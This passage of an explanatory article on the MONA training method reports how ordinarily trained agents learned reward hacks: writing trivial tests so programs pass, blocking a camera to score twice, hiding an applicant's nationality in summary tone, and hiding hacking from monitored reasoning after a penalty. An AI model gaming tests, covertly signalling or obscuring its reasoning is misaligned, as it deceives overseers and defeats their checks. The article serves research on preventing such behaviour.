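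Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under MONA, the agent has no incentive to use an action to influence later situations or later rewards. The agent has an incentive here to influence something if doing so could raise the quantity on which the action is trained. It still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by making an action look more useful than it is.

### The test-writing experiment

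The main experiment with language models used Gemini 1.5 Flash and short Python problems, 649 for training and 500 for evaluation. The model took two actions on each problem:

1. It wrote ten tests. A fixed copy of the same model rated each test from 0 to 1 for whether its input was valid and its expected output correct. The rating ignored coverage, which is how much of the problem the tests checked.
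2. It saw the problem and its tests again and wrote the program. The reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus 0.002 for each character of code.

The reward for the tests had a tenth the weight of the reward for the program. Both training methods used the same rewards, with the test ratings serving as MONA's approval. They differed only in whether the program's reward also trained the writing of the tests.

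The table illustrates the difference with made-up results. It assumes all the tests are correct and leaves out the terms for format and length.

| Tests | Share passed | Credit for the tests, ordinary training | Credit for the tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied tests | 70% | 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 | 0.1 |
| One trivial test, repeated ten times | 100% | 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training favours the trivial tests by 0.3, while MONA gives both sets the same credit.

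After 300 to 400 training steps, both groups of agents wrote better programs, but the agents with ordinary training were already writing narrower tests than the MONA agents. For a problem that required capitalizing the first and last letter of each word, the ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences, single letters and a space.

After about 500 steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote one trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it repeated a test with the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which was already in order, and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. The length penalty slightly favored the hack, since leaving out the sorting saved eight characters and reduced the penalty by 0.016. Later in training, the ordinary agent relied on programs that always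 returned the same value. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, all the tests checked an empty list and the program always returned an empty list.

Farquhar and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. On average, ordinary training produced higher measured reward, but MONA's programs did better on thorough tests that neither agent had seen. The paper plots these scores as learning curves without listing final values. MONA's agents also tried the hack during training, so their advantage did not come from never encountering it.

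However, the approval gave no extra reward for varied tests. The MONA agent's better tests must therefore have come largely from the model's existing behaviour, which MONA left in place. Simple tests may even have earned slightly higher ratings, since they are easier to get right. The experiment is good evidence that MONA can avoid teaching a hack, but it does not show that MONA can teach thorough testing when the overseer ignores coverage.

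The setting was also artificial. The model could already solve such problems, so the researchers made room for improvement by telling it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They acknowledge that this instruction probably affected what it learned. In a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah add that it took considerable effort to get hacks to appear with simple training and in a form that was easy to observe.

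### Blocking the camera

The researchers used a simulated grid to study longer sequences. The agent is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earns a reward of 1 for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 for each move. A camera pointed at the hole ends the attempt when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both boxes into the hole and collect the reward twice.

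*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports final rates from the experiment's published data. Agents with ordinary training blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of attempts, and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the rates were 0.0% and 99.9%.

The overseer in this test had perfect foresight about the intended behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues also tested less accurate forecasts and let the agent optimize rewards several steps ahead. A longer horizon helped the agent complete the task when the forecasts were poor, but it also made hacking more likely. The agent could look further ahead without learning to block the camera when blocking it took more boxes.

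In another test, MONA training started with an agent that always hacked. The agent unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour, which suggests that MONA does more than keep agents from discovering hacks. The approval in this test came from an overseer that knew the whole intended strategy, unlike the ratings in the test-writing experiment.

### Why the forecast must not use the outcome

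If the overseer waits for the final score before judging an action, a successful hack makes its preparatory steps look useful. The overseer then approves those steps, giving them undeserved reward much as ordinary training does. The overseer must therefore judge whether an action seems useful without checking whether it led to a high score.

Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to produce approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

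| What the overseer does | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts how the action would help if the overseer finished the task | Rejects plans that the overseer could not carry out |
| Predicts how the action would help if the agent continued | Misses benefits that the overseer cannot foresee |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a market for bets on the result | The predictor may foresee a hack and report only that the score will be high |
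| Finishes the task and uses the score | The agent can lead the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator and uses the score | The incentives are almost those of ordinary training |
| Uses the real final reward | The method becomes ordinary training |

They tested the fourth approach with a frozen model in place of the overseer. In the task, the agent must summarize a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary. MONA had prevented the agent from secretly passing on the nationality when another model rated the summaries. When approval instead came from the frozen model's score on the loan decision, the agent learned to convey the nationality through the tone of its summaries. Freezing the model did not prevent this, because the agent could still learn to exploit the model's habits.

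Many of the step rewards described earlier, including those from CollabLLM, ProVer, ECA and critics, also depend on what happened after the action. This helps when the final score is reliable, because real results can correct a mistaken judgment about an action. But it is a problem when the agent can influence the score in ways the developer would not want.

Under a ban on outcomes, the overseer can still see some of what happens after an action. In the discussion under the blog post, Shah recommends letting the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each action, such as the page a click opens. This would help the overseer catch simple mistakes without revealing the final score.

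### What the agent can no longer learn

MONA can also prevent an agent from learning good strategies that the overseer does not understand. In a match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move that top players first thought was a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer would probably have expected little benefit from that move, so an agent trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it.

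A MONA agent can still surpass its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval is the value the overseer's own policy would achieve after the action, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as that policy. If approval is instead the value the best possible policy would achieve, MONA finds a best policy.

The earlier example of going left or right shows the gap between these results. If the overseer follows the policy that earns 0, a MONA agent goes right and earns 2/3. This is more than the overseer earns but less than the best trajectory, which starts by going left and earns 1.

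Accuracy dropped when Wei and colleagues trained search agents on isolated turns, which suggests that the loss can be large in practice. This is only indirect evidence about MONA, because they did not design their step rewards to forecast usefulness.

Lengthening the horizon does not always recover the loss. Farquhar and colleagues construct a short task in which an agent that considers one step at a time earns 91, but an agent that considers two steps earns −91. The second agent takes a path that looks better over two steps but later leads to a large penalty.

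MONA also does not prevent hacks that fit into a single action. In the test-writing task, an agent could write a program that recognizes each test input and returns the expected answer without solving the problem. Some agents did this, but the penalty for long code outweighed the reward they gained. A chatbot could also get a better rating by flattering the user in a single reply.

Developers therefore have to choose actions small enough for the overseer to judge. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single actions are usually easier to evaluate than long plans and can do less damage. This argument fails if one action, such as running a long program, can carry out a harmful plan.

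MONA removes the training incentive for multi-step hacks, but it does not guarantee that an agent will avoid them, even when each action is small. A series of actions that each look sensible could lead to a hack by accident. A model could also have goals that differ from its reward and take an action now to commit itself to a later plan.

For these reasons, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, whose reward hacks developers could probably detect and correct. They see it as mainly useful for future systems whose strategies people cannot reliably evaluate, or where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

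### Later tests

A revised version of the paper includes an inconclusive experiment in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to produce collusion, with each agent letting the other win some auctions at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating, including signalling their spending limits through their opening bids, but settled on honest bidding, so there was no lasting hack for MONA to prevent. The researchers suspect that collusion was hard to learn because the attempts were longer and two agents were trained simultaneously.

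Heath tested a more practical setup by replacing the grid's perfect overseer with a learned one. One classifier estimated how likely an action was to be part of intended behaviour, and another estimated how likely it was to be part of a hack. The difference between the two estimates served as approval. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of attempts.

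This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that rarely completes the task has few opportunities to hack. The runs were also short, at most 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings were run only once. Longer training might improve the agent or bring back the hack. The second classifier also needs examples of hacks to learn from, but Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA for cases where the overseer cannot recognize them.

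### When a penalty lands on the wrong output

Even with monitoring, developers must decide which outputs a reward should train. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that earns money by sending malicious software and loses reward when a scanner detects the code. Ordinary training could teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the agent would gain nothing from compressing the code unless the overseer thought this was useful for the task.

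*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a related problem in a Google training run, where a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the decline. The run was small and did not contribute to a released model, but it shows that a penalty can teach a model to stop mentioning a behaviour without stopping the behaviour. Hiding the reasoning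 may not always prevent this, since *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports that penalizing only the final output can also make the reasoning less open.
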